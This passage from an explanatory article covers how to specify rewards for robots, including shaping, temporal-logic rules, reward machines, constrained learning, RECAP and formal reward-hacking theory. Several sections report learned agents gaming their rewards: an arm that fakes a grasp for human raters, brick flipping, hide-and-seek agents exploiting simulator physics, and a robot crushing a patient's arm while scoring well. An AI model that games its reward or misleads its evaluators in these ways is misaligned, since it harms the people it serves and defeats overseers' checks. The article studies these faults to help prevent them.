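The guarantee covers which policy is best, but not how fast the robot finds it. *Benchmarking Potential Based Rewards* found that potential-based bonuses needed less careful tuning of their weights than ordinary ones, but sped up a humanoid robot's learning only marginally more. Shaping also preserves any mistake in the original reward, so if the scale under the bin gives a crushed box full marks, it will still do so after shaping.

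Klassen notes that the ideal potential is the best policy's expected return from each state. Recent systems try to learn something similar from data. *Event2Reward* (2026) trains a model to estimate progress from recordings and uses the estimate as the potential. The estimate has to fall when the robot loses progress, for example because an item slips out of the gripper. Otherwise the robot earns a bonus for a movement that sets it back.

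### Rules with deadlines and limits

In a weighted sum, enough speed can compensate for too much force. A warehouse might instead want a rule such as "place the item within 15 seconds and never press harder than 40 newtons". *Signal temporal logic* (STL) expresses such rules as formulas about sensor readings over time. A direct translation would be:

eventually within 15 s (item inside the bin) AND always (force ≤ 40 N)

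This formula has a mistake in it. An item that is inside the bin for an instant satisfies the first half, even if an elastic band then throws it out, as sometimes happened to Amazon's stowing robot. In English, "place" implies that the item stays where it was put. The formula has to state this:

eventually within 15 s (inside the bin for the next 5 s) AND always (force ≤ 40 N)

A program can check whether a recorded trajectory satisfies the formula and compute a number for how much it does so. Wan and colleagues call this number the *satisfaction margin*. It is positive if the trajectory satisfies the formula and negative if the trajectory violates it, and its size indicates how close the trajectory came to the boundary. "Always" takes the lowest margin over the period, "eventually" takes the highest, and "and" takes the smaller of its two sides' margins. Since centimetres and newtons aren't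 comparable, the designer has to choose a scale for each. The table divides depth inside the bin by 5 cm and spare force by 40 N.

| | Trajectory A | Trajectory B |
|---|---|---|
| Item comes to rest after | 12 s | 9 s |
| Smallest depth inside the bin over the next 5 s | 3 cm | 4 cm |
| Placement margin | 3/5 = 0.60 | 4/5 = 0.80 |
| Highest force | 30 N | 46 N |
| Force margin | (40 − 30)/40 = 0.25 | (40 − 46)/40 = −0.15 |
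| Margin for the whole rule | 0.25 | −0.15 |

Trajectory B is faster and puts the item deeper into the bin, but it fails because it uses too much force, which speed and depth can't offset. Changing the scales can change how the trajectories rank, but not which ones pass.

The margin can serve as a reward, but it has two drawbacks. It is no higher for finishing in 9 seconds than in 12, since both meet the deadline. It also depends only on the tightest condition, so a deeper placement would not raise trajectory A's reward until the trajectory used less force. TGPO, a method described by Wan and colleagues, works around this by splitting a formula into subgoals and standing conditions, then building a dense reward in stages.

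Checking a success criterion also requires measurements. The robot can sense force directly, but it must estimate depth inside the bin from images. SafeManip, another system in the survey, checks temporal safety rules using object positions read from a simulator, and leaves checks on real hardware for future work.

### Reward machines for tasks with several stages

For a stowing robot, closed bands are a sign of success at the end of an attempt but not at the beginning, so a reward based only on the current camera image can't treat them correctly. A *reward machine*, which Rodrigo Toro Icarte, Toryn Klassen and colleagues introduced in 2018, adds memory through a short list of stages, with events that move the task from one stage to another and a reward for each move.

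| Current stage | Event | Next stage | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Holding the item | Bands are clear of the opening | Ready to insert | 0.1 |
| Ready to insert | Item is fully inside | Inserted | 0.2 |
| Inserted | Bands have closed over the item | Finished | 1 |
| Any unfinished stage | Item is dropped or damaged | Failed | 0 |

The policy receives the current stage as an input alongside its camera images. No event leads back to an earlier stage, so the robot can't earn the 0.1 repeatedly by opening and closing the bands. The learning algorithm can use the list to work out what a movement would have earned at each stage, so it can learn more from every attempt. But each event still needs a detector, and "item is damaged" is as hard to detect as it would be with any other reward.

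Designers can combine stages with potentials. Klassen describes an experiment by Ng and colleagues in which an agent had to collect four numbered flags in order and then reach a goal. They included the number of flags collected in the state and set the potential to −(5 − n − 0.5)/5 · t, where n is the number of subgoals completed and t is the estimated number of steps needed to reach the goal directly. The potential rises from −0.9t at the start to −0.1t after the fourth flag.

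*Beyond Pixels* (2026) uses a similar idea for real robot arms, because in manipulation a near miss, such as dropping the object at the last moment, can look almost the same as success. A count of completed milestones gives the robot a steadier signal, and because the count is part of the state, the guarantee about the best policy still holds.

### Keeping a limit separate from the goal

*Constrained learning* keeps the limit out of the reward. The algorithm looks for the policy with the highest return among those that hold an unwanted quantity, such as the number of broken items, below a set level on average.

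A limit on breakage can lead to a different policy than a weighted sum does. Suppose a robot has a quick method that takes 10 seconds per item and breaks 4 items in 1,000, and a careful one that takes 14 seconds and breaks 1 in 1,000. The warehouse accepts at most 2 broken items in 1,000. The fastest permitted policy uses the quick method for a third of the items and averages 12.7 seconds per item.

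No fixed penalty reliably leads to that policy. If the penalty for a broken item is less than 1,333 seconds of robot time, the quick method always scores better and the robot exceeds the limit. If the penalty is higher, the careful method always scores better and the robot is slower than necessary. At exactly 1,333 seconds, every mixture of the two methods scores the same. Many constrained algorithms therefore adjust the penalty during training, raising it while breakages are above the limit and lowering it while they are below.

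Algorithms that adjust the penalty for breakages need enough data to estimate how often breakages happen. At the permitted rate, a batch of 300 attempts would contain 0.6 breakages on average, so a batch would often contain none and the algorithm would lower the penalty by mistake.

A limit on an average also permits occasional violations. To enforce a 40-newton limit on every movement, something must check each action before the robot carries it out. Wan and colleagues describe such a *safety layer*, which Jakob Thumm and Matthias Althoff built for a simulated arm working next to a person. It allows an action only if the arm could still stop completely before the person could come within its range, and otherwise stops the arm. The arm also learned a better policy with the layer, because collisions no longer cut its training episodes short. The protection depends on how well the layer predicts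 where the person and the arm can go.

### What a single reward function cannot express

Abel, Dabney and colleagues (2021) asked in *On the Expressivity of Markov Reward* which tasks a reward function can describe if it depends only on the current state and action. They considered three ways of stating a task: a set of acceptable policies, a ranking of policies, and a ranking of trajectories. For each, they found tasks that no such reward function can capture.

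A warehouse version needs only two jars. They arrive one after the other, and the robot may put them in bin A or bin B, as long as both go in the same bin. Suppose its state shows which jar it is holding but not where the first one went. Let r₁ and r₂ be the rewards for placing each jar. Then

[r₁(A) + r₂(A)] + [r₁(B) + r₂(B)] = [r₁(A) + r₂(B)] + [r₁(B) + r₂(A)]

The left side is the total for the two acceptable plans, and the right side is the total for the two unacceptable ones. If both acceptable plans earn the maximum, both unacceptable plans must earn it too. The reward function can favour bin A or bin B, but it can't express "either, provided they match".

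Adding the first jar's location to the state, as a reward machine would, solves this problem. Other limits are harder to get around. Joar Skalse and Alessandro Abate (2023) studied tasks with several objectives, tasks in which risk matters as well as the average outcome, and tasks that depend on what the robot *could* do, such as "always remain able to put the item back". They concluded that most tasks in each class can't be expressed with a single reward of this kind.

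Michael Bowling and colleagues (2023) show in *Settling the Reward Hypothesis* that a reward function can capture people's preferences if those preferences satisfy the standard axioms of expected utility theory, plus a condition on how they treat delay. A manager who would accept no increase in the risk of injury, however small, for any gain in speed violates one of those axioms. A large penalty for injuries only approximates that preference, because the robot would still accept some added risk for a large enough gain in speed. These are mathematical results, and none of the three papers measures how often real robot tasks run into these limits.

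### Letting demonstrations carry the specification

For large robot models, engineers often begin without a reward function. According to *Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026), a survey of such models, the default is to collect demonstrations on the target robot and train the model to reproduce them. One improved version of this method raised a model's average success rate from 76.5% to 97.1% on LIBERO, a set of simulated tasks.

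The demonstrations then act as the specification. The model learns the operators' gentle handling without a rule about force, but it also learns their hesitations and bad habits, because the usual training objective measures only how far the model's actions differ from the recorded ones. That objective can penalize a harmless difference in the arm's path as much as a small extra squeeze that crushes the box.

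Physical Intelligence, a company that builds general-purpose robot models, writes that imitation alone easily gets a robot to succeed about half the time, but very rarely gets it to succeed every time. Small mistakes put the robot in situations that the demonstrations don't cover, where it makes larger mistakes. Recordings of the robot's own attempts cover these situations, but copying them would teach it to repeat its mistakes, so some signal has to separate the good actions from the bad.

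### RECAP, step by step

Physical Intelligence's answer is RECAP, short for "RL with Experience and Corrections via Advantage-conditioned Policies". Amin, Aniceto and colleagues (2025), in *π∗0.6*, describe the procedure:

1. They pre-train a policy and a separate *value function* on tens of thousands of hours of demonstrations from many tasks and robots. The value function estimates how many steps remain until the task is done.
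2. They fine-tune the policy on demonstrations of one task, such as making espresso.
3. The robot attempts the task, and people label each episode a success or a failure. In some episodes an expert takes over by remote control to correct a mistake.
4. The labels determine the reward. Each step costs 1, a successful ending adds nothing, and a failed ending costs a large fixed amount. The researchers retrain the value function on all the data for the task.
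5. The value function gives each action an *advantage*, a measure of how much better it turned out than expected. The software marks the action as positive if its advantage exceeds a threshold for that task, and as negative otherwise. Expert corrections always count as positive.
6. The researchers retrain the policy on all the data, good and bad, with the mark as an extra input. When the robot goes to work, they set the mark to positive.

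They can then repeat steps 3 to 6. The advantage solves the credit assignment problem from the espresso example. Suppose the value function predicts 600 more steps, and 50 steps later it predicts 500. The robot has used 50 steps to get 100 steps closer to finishing, so the advantage is +50. If a bad grip instead raises the prediction to 700, the advantage is 600 − 50 − 700 = −150, and the grip is penalized long before the episode fails. This is the same calculation as potential-based shaping with the value function as the potential, so RECAP in effect turns a sparse label into dense feedback.

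The tasks had explicit success criteria. For espresso, the robot had to complete every step within 200 seconds without a critical mistake, such as spilling the coffee. For box assembly, it had to fold, label and stack a cardboard box within 600 seconds. Practice on the robot more than doubled the number of successes per hour for espresso and for folding varied laundry, and roughly halved the failure rate. Success rates reached at least 90% on every task except varied laundry. The robot also made espresso for 13 hours straight.

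The amount of practice was modest. For T-shirts and shorts, two rounds of 300 attempts without human corrections raised throughput by 50%. Box assembly took 600 unassisted attempts and 360 with corrections per round. Its throughput fell after the first round, then doubled in the second. The conference version (Amin, Aniceto and colleagues, 2026) adds a test of whether the unassisted attempts are needed. On the same laundry task, training on only demonstrations and corrections gave worse results.

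One experiment tested whether a stricter criterion changes the behaviour. A folded T-shirt counted as a success only if its collar was centred and facing up, and each attempt started from a position in which the earlier policy often got this wrong. After two rounds of 600 attempts, the robot succeeded 97% of the time. The labels were enough to remove the fault, but the researchers had chosen a starting position that made it common. If the fault had been as rare as damage by Amazon's stowing robot, 600 attempts would have included only one or two examples.

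The reward also has the single-label problem of Amazon's planner. Human raters judge several aspects of each episode, but the researchers combine these judgments into one label, so a spilled coffee and one that arrives a second late count as equally bad. The failure penalty also determines how much time the robot must save to make up for a failure. The robot acts 50 times a second, so if one failure were penalized as much as 10,000 steps (200 seconds), an extra failure per 100 attempts would increase the total reward if it saved more than two seconds on each attempt.

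### RECAP's successors

*SOP* (2026) runs RECAP while the robots are working and sends them updated policies as training proceeds. It trains one policy for several tasks. This shared policy succeeded 75% of the time at restocking a freezer, the same as a policy trained for that task alone. At restocking an open cooler, it succeeded 80% of the time, compared with 86% for the single-task policy.

*SimPT* (2026) addresses a weakness in RECAP's advantage labels. RECAP fits its value function to the same episodes it then labels, so the function may partly memorise their outcomes. A refined version raised success on held-out simulated tests from 76.50% to 79.36%, with 1,400 trials each. If the trials were independent, the gain is about 1.8 standard errors, which is encouraging but could still be due to chance.

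*RL Token* (Xu, Springenberg and colleagues), published by Physical Intelligence in March 2026, describes a faster method for very precise work. The method leaves the large model unchanged and trains a small network to adjust its movements. A human supervisor gives a sparse reward of 1 or 0 at the end of each episode. Within a few hours of practice, success on a difficult screw-insertion task rose from 20% to 65%. A sparse reward is enough here because the large model already gets close to the goal.

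In *π0.7*, Ai, Amin and colleagues (2026) move part of the specification into the prompt. They label training episodes with their length and a quality score from 1 to 5, and mark the segments that contain mistakes. At run time, they prompt the model for a fast episode with quality 5 and no mistakes. Without further training on each task, this one model matched the RECAP specialists' success rates on espresso, boxes and laundry, and had higher throughput on boxes and varied laundry. It still relied on RECAP, because its training data included episodes from the RECAP-trained robots. Versions without the labels or without the robots' own attempts did worse.

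A quality score can record differences that a success label loses, such as whether a fold is neat or barely acceptable. But annotators assign the scores, so asking the robot for quality 5 means asking for whatever they considered a 5. If they looked for neat folding but not strained seams, the robot won't learn from the scores to protect the seams.

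## Why do reward functions that look right produce the wrong behaviour?

Designers usually check a reward function against the behaviours they have in mind, such as placing the box, dropping it or running out of time. During training, the agent tries many more behaviours and moves towards whichever scores highest. A reward function can therefore correctly rank every behaviour its designer considered and still give its highest score to one the designer never considered.

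### When is a proxy safe to maximise?

The tea robot that earned more by dropping its box was an informal example of reward hacking. Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022), in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, gave the first formal definition. Let J₁(π) be the expected return of policy π under the true reward, and J₂(π) its expected return under the proxy. The pair of rewards is *hackable* if the robot could follow two policies, π and π′, for which

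J₁(π) < J₁(π′) and J₂(π) > J₂(π′)

A proxy reward is *hackable* if switching from some policy π′ to another policy π raises the proxy score but makes the real result worse. If no such pair of policies exists, the proxy is *unhackable*, and raising its score never makes the real result worse.

Their example is a robot that can clean an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen.

| True value of attic, bedroom, kitchen | Proxy reward | Result |
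|---|---|---|
| 1, 1, 1 | 1, 1, 0 | Unhackable |
| 1, 1, 1 | 1, 0, 0 | Hackable: the attic alone outscores the bedroom and kitchen together |
| 1, 1.5, 2 | 1, 1, 1 | Unhackable |
| 1, 1.5, 3 | 1, 1, 1 | Hackable: the attic and bedroom outscore the kitchen, which is worth more |

Roughly, a designer can leave things out of a reward function if the omitted things together matter no more than any single thing that stays in. A warehouse reward that leaves out damage fails this test, because an intact jar matters more than a few saved seconds.

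Even the proxy in the top row is safe only because the robot either cleans a room or doesn't. If the robot could also act at random, the proxy could give worse behaviour a higher score. A robot that cleans only the attic, on one day in ten, has an expected proxy score of 0.1, while one that cleans only the kitchen, every day, scores 0 despite doing ten times as much good.

Skalse and colleagues proved that this problem is general. If the robot may choose its actions with any probabilities, a proxy is unhackable only if it ranks all policies exactly as the true reward does, or if one of the two rewards gives every policy the same score. This remains true when only near-optimal policies are considered. For a finite set of policies, a useful unhackable proxy exists, provided the policies differ in more than one way in how often they visit each state and take each action. *Imperfect World Models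 are Exploitable* (2026) corrects the original condition to this one.

The definition is so strict that one wrongly ranked pair of policies makes a proxy hackable, even if training would never reach either policy. Skalse and colleagues acknowledge this and stress that a hackable reward will not necessarily be hacked. They cite experiments by Pan and colleagues (2022), in which deliberately imperfect proxies led to hacking in 5 of 9 settings. The theorem rules out a general guarantee, but how often hacking happens is an empirical question.

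### Eight checks on driving rewards

The most detailed audit of published reward functions comes from research on self-driving cars. *Reward (Mis)design for Autonomous Driving* reviews 19 papers, 10 of them in depth, usually with help from their authors. It sets out eight checks that require little or no agent training. A reward function that fails any of the first four is faulty, and failing any of the other four is a warning that it may be.

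| Check | Sign of trouble | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Unsafe shaping | The reward encourages a way of driving, such as keeping to the lane centre, instead of an outcome | 13 of 19 papers, and arguably 2 more |
| Order of preference | A clearly worse trip scores higher | 7 of 9 rewards |
| Risk tolerance | Driving outscores staying parked at an unacceptable crash rate | 9 of 9 rewards |
| Loopholes | The trained car collects reward through unwanted behaviour | No catastrophic cases; one car kept to the track centre at the expense of a better line |
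| Missing outcomes | The reward ignores something important, such as passenger comfort | Not counted |
| Double counting | Two terms penalise the same outcome, such as a collision and its repair bill | Not counted |
| Trial and error | The designer adjusts the reward until the car behaves well | All 8 papers whose authors described their process |
| Incomplete description | The paper omits the exact reward, discount factor, time step or ending conditions | 9 of 10 papers |

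To check how the reward functions ranked outcomes, the researchers compared a car that crashes halfway to its destination with one that stays parked. Of the nine reward functions for which they could calculate both scores, seven scored the crash higher. None of the eight shaped rewards they studied in depth had a guarantee like the one for potential-based shaping. For example, a penalty for changing lanes also discourages a car from moving away from an erratic driver.

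A later survey, *A Review of Reward Functions for Reinforcement Learning* (Abouelazm, Michel and Zöllner, 2024), found similar faults. It describes many rewards with one fixed collision penalty, so the agent is penalised as much for a slow bump as for hitting a pedestrian at speed. Nine of the publications reviewed left out comfort.

### How much risk does the reward tolerate?

The risk check is the most instructive because it can expose a reward that ranks every single outcome correctly. It asks how likely a crash would have to be before setting off scored no better than staying parked. If q is that probability and G is the return, then

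G(parked) = (1 − q) · G(success) + q · G(crash)

q = [G(success) − G(parked)] / [G(success) − G(crash)]

*Towards Improving Reward Design in RL* (Muslimani, Johnstonbaugh et al., 2025) uses a simple driving reward of 10 for a safe trip, 0 for staying parked and −50 for a crash. These values rank the outcomes correctly, and the crash penalty looks severe, but driving has a higher expected reward than staying parked as long as the car crashes on fewer than one trip in six (10/(10 + 50)).

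The driving audit converted these probabilities into kilometres per collision and compared them with American accident statistics. Even under the strictest of the nine rewards, a car could crash 2,000 times as often as the researchers roughly estimated a drunk 16- or 17-year-old would, and still score at least as well as a parked car. One of the nine was designed for a racing game, where real-world standards don't apply.

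The same calculation applies to a warehouse robot that has to carry a box 20 metres. The robot earns 1 point per metre and 10 for delivery, and loses 25 if it crushes the box, which ends the episode. It can also leave the box for a person to move. To discourage delay, the designer then adds a penalty of 0.2 points per second. Episodes last up to 100 seconds.

| Outcome | Original reward | With the time cost |
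|---|---|---|
| Delivers the box after 40 s | 30 | 22 |
| Leaves the box alone for 100 s | 0 | −20 |
| Crushes the box halfway, after 20 s | −15 | −19 |
| Damage rate at which trying stops paying | 67% | None |

The original reward ranks the three outcomes correctly, yet trying to move the box scores better than leaving it as long as the robot crushes fewer than two boxes in three. To lower that threshold to one in 1,000, the designer would have to raise the penalty for crushing a box from 25 to 29,980. Once the time penalty is included, even certain damage scores better than leaving the box alone, because crushing it ends the episode and the time penalty stops accumulating. Abouelazm and colleagues describe the same fault in driving, where a car stuck behind an obstacle may score better by hitting it than by being penalised for every second it waits.

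A robot trained on the original reward might not crush many boxes, since it scores 45 points fewer for crushing a box than for delivering one. The limit matters when the robot encounters a box it can't move safely, because it would have almost no incentive to decline the request. Amazon's picking robot, by comparison, declined about a fifth of its requests.

Early in training, when the robot still damages many boxes, a very large penalty for damage may teach it to leave them all alone. *Reward (Mis)design for Autonomous Driving* recommends starting from a competent policy, or starting with a small penalty and raising it to its proper value as the robot improves.

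### What happens when experts tune a reward by hand?

In *The Perils of Trial-and-Error Reward Design*, Booth, Knox and colleagues (2023) watched 30 people with training in reinforcement learning, most of them graduate students, design rewards in individual one-hour sessions. The rewards were for an agent in a small grid with food in one corner and water in another. The agent had to spend as many of its 200 steps as possible not hungry, but it could eat only when it wasn't thirsty.

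Participants chose a learning algorithm, its settings and four reward values, one for each combination of hungry or not and thirsty or not. A reward of 1 for every step without hunger and 0 otherwise would have specified the task exactly, and all the available algorithms could learn from it. Even so, 97% of participants added other incentives. Of the submitted rewards, 83% led to the right optimal behaviour when food and water were in neighbouring corners, but only 47% did when they were in opposite corners.

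The usual mistake was to choose a reward for each situation separately and forget that the algorithm adds the rewards up. One participant assigned 1 for being neither hungry nor thirsty, −0.35 for being only thirsty, 0.3 for being only hungry and −1 for being both. Under this reward function, the agent's best policy is to stay at the water and drink indefinitely, earning 0.3 per step, because walking to the food risks becoming thirsty as well as hungry, which gives −1. Only 30% of participants mentioned the effect of accumulated reward.

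Many participants also abandoned rewards that worked better than the ones they submitted. Of the 22 who tried several rewards and submitted one that was valid in the easy layout, 15 had earlier tried one that did much better with at least one of three standard algorithms. Booth and colleagues call this *overfitting* a reward to a learning algorithm or its settings. In a separate test, one reward produced an average of 232,055 steps without hunger over training with the DDQN algorithm, but only 107 with A2C. The researchers also ranked 5,196 rewards by how well an agent learned from them, then changed the discount factor from 0.99 to 0.8 and ranked them again. The correlation between the two rankings was 0.07, where 1 would mean the same order.

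The study used one toy task with a fixed amount of training, so its percentages may not carry over to robots. But the trial-and-error reward design it examines is common. Of the 24 practitioners the researchers surveyed, 92% had designed their latest reward this way. A company that tunes a reward by trial and error and later changes its learning algorithm should test the reward again.

### Two early cases in robot manipulation

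In OpenAI's *Learning from human preferences* (2017), people compared pairs of short video clips, and the system learned a reward from their choices. In a grasping task, a simulated robot arm trained almost from scratch placed its hand between the camera and the object, so that it only appeared to be holding the object. The viewers had a single camera angle and couldn't judge depth. Adding thick white lines to the scene fixed the problem. The reward was flawed because it relied on judgments of something people couldn't see clearly, and a reward from a learned judge can fail in the same way.

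The other case involved a reward written by hand. In *Data-efficient Deep Reinforcement Learning for Dexterous Manipulation* (2017), Popov, Heess and colleagues trained an arm to stack one Lego brick on another. The arm earned 0.125 for reaching the brick, 0.25 for lifting it at least 3 cm and 1 for stacking it. They treated the lift as a sign of a grasp, assuming that a brick 3 cm up must be in the gripper. In an early version, the program calculated the grasping reward from the wrong point on the brick, and the arm earned it by flipping the brick over, which presumably raised that point without a grasp.

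Popov and colleagues had two further problems with their partial rewards. The arm sometimes gripped the brick in a way that made stacking impossible. At other times it kept holding the brick, because letting go would have ended the grasping reward before the stacking reward began.

*A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design* (2026) examines simulated humanoids on a benchmark whose hand-written rewards score walking and crawling. Nine of 67 trained policies earned more than 75% of the available reward, but human raters found all nine unnatural. To test whether the reward was at fault, the researchers programmed two absurd movements, hopping while facing backwards and rocking in place, and both scored about as well as the trained policies. In an assistive task, a simulated robot scored well for scratching a patient's itch even though it at one point pressed on the patient's arm with over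 3,000 newtons, about the weight of 300 kilograms.

The humanoid and the itch-scratching robot existed only in simulation. *CriticHack* (2026) includes tests on a physical robot. In those tests, policies trained on a learned judge's reward handled the wrong object more often than policies trained on a repaired version of that reward.

### Does better engineering solve the problem?

There is a good case that designers can fix or avoid these faults. Popov and colleagues corrected the grasping and brick-flipping faults once they had seen them, and their final stacking policy succeeded from 95.5% of 1,000 random starting positions. A short calculation would have exposed the driving rewards that ranked crashing above staying parked. Better training methods can also remove the need for risky rewards for intermediate steps. When Popov and colleagues started episodes at points along successful attempts,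 the arm learned to stack from the final success reward alone. RECAP's robots likewise needed no separate rewards for reaching or grasping.

These repairs depended on someone noticing the behaviour and recognising it as wrong. *AI Finds A Way* (Dharna, Lu and colleagues, 2026) collects 26 accounts of unexpected behaviour, including one in which repairs led to new exploits. In a simulated game of hide-and-seek, the hiders won by running away forever, so the researchers enclosed the playing area. The hiders later learned to push ramps out through the new walls by exploiting a flaw in the simulated physics.

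That flaw was in the simulator, and correcting the reward would not have removed it. Dharna and colleagues separate faulty rewards from faulty training environments for this reason, though they admit the boundary is blurred. They conclude that designers should keep distrusting a new objective even after extensive testing.

Part of the work of repairing a reward function can be automated. *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (Hatgis-Kessell, Bhamidipaty and Brunskill, 2025) describes a method that adds a learned correction to the designer's reward. The method trains a policy on the current reward, pairs its attempts with those of a safe reference policy, and collects judgments of which attempt in each pair is better. Where these judgments contradict the designer's reward, the method mainly lowers the score of the worse attempt, because most known cases of hacking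 come from rewards that score some behaviour too highly. On a set of reward-hacking benchmarks, it matched or beat the alternatives with substantially fewer comparisons.

The method needs a reference policy and someone who can tell which attempt is better. The experiments used a formula to supply the preferences, so they don't show how well the repair works when a person overlooks damage.

Better engineering therefore works well against frequent, visible faults, but less well against faults that appear only in unusual layouts or affect something nobody is measuring.

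### What can a reward metric detect?

Some numerical tests also compare rewards without training a robot on each one, by measuring the distance between a proposed reward and a trusted one. *Reward Models in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2025) describes EPIC, which removes differences due only to potential-based shaping and then measures how closely the two rewards correlate. A small EPIC distance limits how much worse the resulting policy can be than one optimized for the trusted reward. STARC, a newer family of measures, also gives a lower bound on that difference, but *Reward Distance Comparisons Under Transition Sparsity* (2025) notes that its most accurate versions need much more computation.

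These distances are useful for checking a simplified reward against a full one. They don't help a designer who has no trusted reward, and if the trusted reward leaves out damage, a copy with the same omission gets a perfect result.

Muslimani and colleagues compare the proposed reward with people's rankings instead. Their *Trajectory Alignment Coefficient* counts the pairs of outcomes that the person and the reward put in the same order (P) and in opposite orders (Q). With no ties, it equals

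(P − Q) / (P + Q)

The score runs from −1 for opposite rankings to 1 for full agreement. Suppose a warehouse manager ranks delivering the box first, leaving it second and crushing it last. The box-moving reward with the time cost reverses one of the three pairs of outcomes, so it scores (2 − 1)/3, or 0.33, which reveals the fault. The original reward scores 1, although it allows damage to two boxes in three.

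The coefficient can expose that fault too, but this depends on which comparisons someone thinks to include. Suppose the manager also ranks a gamble, and would rather leave the boxes alone than have a robot deliver nine in ten and crush the tenth. The original reward gives this gamble an average of 25.5 points, compared with 0 for leaving the box. The reward now gets one of six pairs wrong, and the coefficient falls to 0.67.

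In a study with 11 practitioners, participants picked rewards that trained good policies 41% more often when they had access to the coefficient. The study used the same hungry-and-thirsty grid as Booth and colleagues. *The Trajectory Alignment Coefficient in Two Acts* (2026) extends the work to hand-tuning rewards for a simulated lunar lander and to training reward models.

Neither kind of metric shows whether a particular algorithm can learn from a reward. A sparse reward can rank every outcome correctly while an untrained robot learns almost nothing from it. Human rankings are also limited by what people can observe. *A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design* had two of its own researchers judge task completion from videos. Their ratings had a correlation of 0.78 with the benchmark's scores on ordinary manipulation tasks, but only 0.36 on assistive tasks, where success depends on forces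 that are hard to see. If a manager ranks the box robot's attempts from video, a delivery with a cracked jar inside an undamaged box will count as good.

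## Why can a task not be fully specified without knowing what it is for?

A designer can only check outcomes that somebody has thought of. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (Amodei, Olah et al., 2016) gives the example of a robot rewarded for moving a box across a room. The reward depends only on the box, so if a vase of water stands in the quickest route, the robot will probably knock it over.

A penalty for broken vases would stop an agent from breaking vases, but it wouldn't protect the walls, the electrical sockets, or different objects in other rooms. A reward function that covers only part of the environment gives the rest a value of zero, so an agent that maximises it may do major damage elsewhere for a tiny gain on the task. Amodei and colleagues suggest that designers usually mean something closer to "perform task X subject to common-sense constraints on the environment", but nobody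 has a list of those constraints.

*Incomplete Contracting and AI Alignment* (Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield, 2018) compares the robot with a person hired to do the same job. In this version, the robot learns its route in an empty room and the vase appears later. The person's contract pays her for each box moved and, like the reward function, does not mention vases. She walks around the vase anyway, and the paper uses the economics and law of contracts to explain why.

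### Why contracts have gaps

A *complete contract* would state what a worker earns for every action in every situation. Economists and lawyers accept that people can rarely write one. Even a simple agreement to deliver 100 pounds of peas on Tuesday for $200 leaves out what happens if a hurricane destroys the crop or the peas arrive rotten. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield list the known reasons for such gaps and match them with reasons reward functions go wrong. The table adds a warehouse example to five of them.

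| Why contracts have gaps | Parallel in reward design | Warehouse illustration |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody thought of the situation | Unforeseen side effects | A vase appears on a route that was clear in training |
| Working out and drafting every term costs too much | Engineering time is limited | A million products, each fragile in its own way |
| A court could not verify the condition | No known method can learn it | A jar cracked inside an undamaged box |
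| The parties expect to renegotiate | The designer expects to revise the reward | Engineers reset the penalty for drops after a month of data |
| A third party will settle disputes | A third party fills in the missing judgment | An annotator decides whether a protruding item is a defect |

Better drafting helps with the first two rows, but even the most careful designer will leave some gaps. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield therefore regard misspecified rewards as routine and largely unavoidable, and think researchers should ask how to design a good incomplete reward.

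Incomplete contracts still work because they come with *implied terms*, unwritten obligations that a court or community would recognise. If the worker breaks the vase, her employer may charge her for it or fire her, other employers may hear about it, and she may feel guilty. She can predict all this even if nobody has discussed vases with her. Implied terms also protect her, since nobody would expect her to finish the job if the employer locked her out of the building.

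A robot trained on a reward for moving boxes has no such background. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield argue that it needs a way to predict which actions people would condemn and to penalize those actions. They advise against building in one community's norms, because norms vary too much between places and situations.

Their variations on the example show that the worker also has to know why the boxes are needed and who will be affected. Suppose the boxes contain equipment that trauma patients need urgently, and she can only deliver them in time by knocking over the vase. If nobody cares about the vase, she should knock it over. But she may have reason not to if the vase is sacred and the patients believe that breaking it would anger the gods and slow their recovery. The instruction and the room are the same in both cases, so she can't decide what to do from those alone.

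A robot does not always need to understand the purpose of its task. If it works in a fenced cell with ten known products, an engineer who knows the purpose can turn it into rules, including rules for foreseeable misuse. Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues (2018) accept in *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability* that explicit penalties can be enough in a narrow set of environments. But when the robot meets a situation that the engineer did not foresee, someone or something has to decide what it should do while the work is under way.

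### Rewarding speed can damage care

Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield take two lessons from contract economics. One comes from a 1991 paper by Bengt Holmström and Paul Milgrom about jobs with several parts, only some of which an employer can measure. If a school pays teachers according to test scores, they may spend more time on test preparation and less on creative problem-solving. A fixed salary can produce better teaching, even though the school then sets pay without using the scores it has.

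A robot's job also has several parts. Fetching coffee, for example, includes not hurting anyone in the break room. Suppose a warehouse robot can use three methods to stow items. The warehouse gains 1 point of value for each item stowed and loses 10 for each item broken, but the sensors detect only one breakage in ten.

| Method | Stowed per hour | Broken per hour | Real value | Measured reward | Reward with speed at one-tenth weight |
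|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Careful | 200 | 2 | 180 | 198 | 18 |
| Brisk | 220 | 5 | 170 | 215 | 17 |
| Rushed | 240 | 15 | 90 | 225 | 9 |

The measured reward is higher for the rushed method, even though that method is worth half as much to the warehouse as the careful one. Reducing the weight on speed to a tenth ranks the methods correctly. Multiplying the breakage penalty by ten would do the same, provided the designer knows how many breakages the sensors miss.

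If the sensors cannot detect any breakages, neither correction works, because any reward for speed, however small, favours the rushed method. It may be better to leave speed out of the reward and let the robot learn its pace from demonstrations by careful workers.

The comparison with teachers is limited because a teacher on a fixed salary still has reasons to teach well, such as professional pride and concern for the pupils. Nothing comparable leads a robot trained only on a reward to do what the reward leaves out. Weakening the measured incentive therefore helps only if something else, such as demonstrations or a general model's prior training, gets the robot to do those parts of the task well.

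### What if the agent gets the whole business?

The other lesson is that an employer who cannot specify everything an agent should do can sometimes sell the agent the business. The agent pays a fixed sum and keeps whatever the business earns, so it bears the cost of every broken vase and lost customer. In theory this aligns the agent's interests perfectly, provided that it doesn't mind risk and can afford the price.

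"Selling the firm" to an AI system means rewarding it for the wider result instead of the narrow task. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield use the example of software that tags photographs on a social network. Its designers could also reward it for the network's size and advertising revenue, and penalise it for bad publicity. An offensive tag would then lower its score even if nobody had written a rule against it.

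In a warehouse, a month's profit would be far too weak and late a signal to teach a robot how hard to squeeze, because one crushed box barely affects it. Profit also leaves out harm to people who can't make the company pay for it. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield acknowledge that selling the firm is equivalent to giving the robot people's true utility function, which designers don't know how to write.

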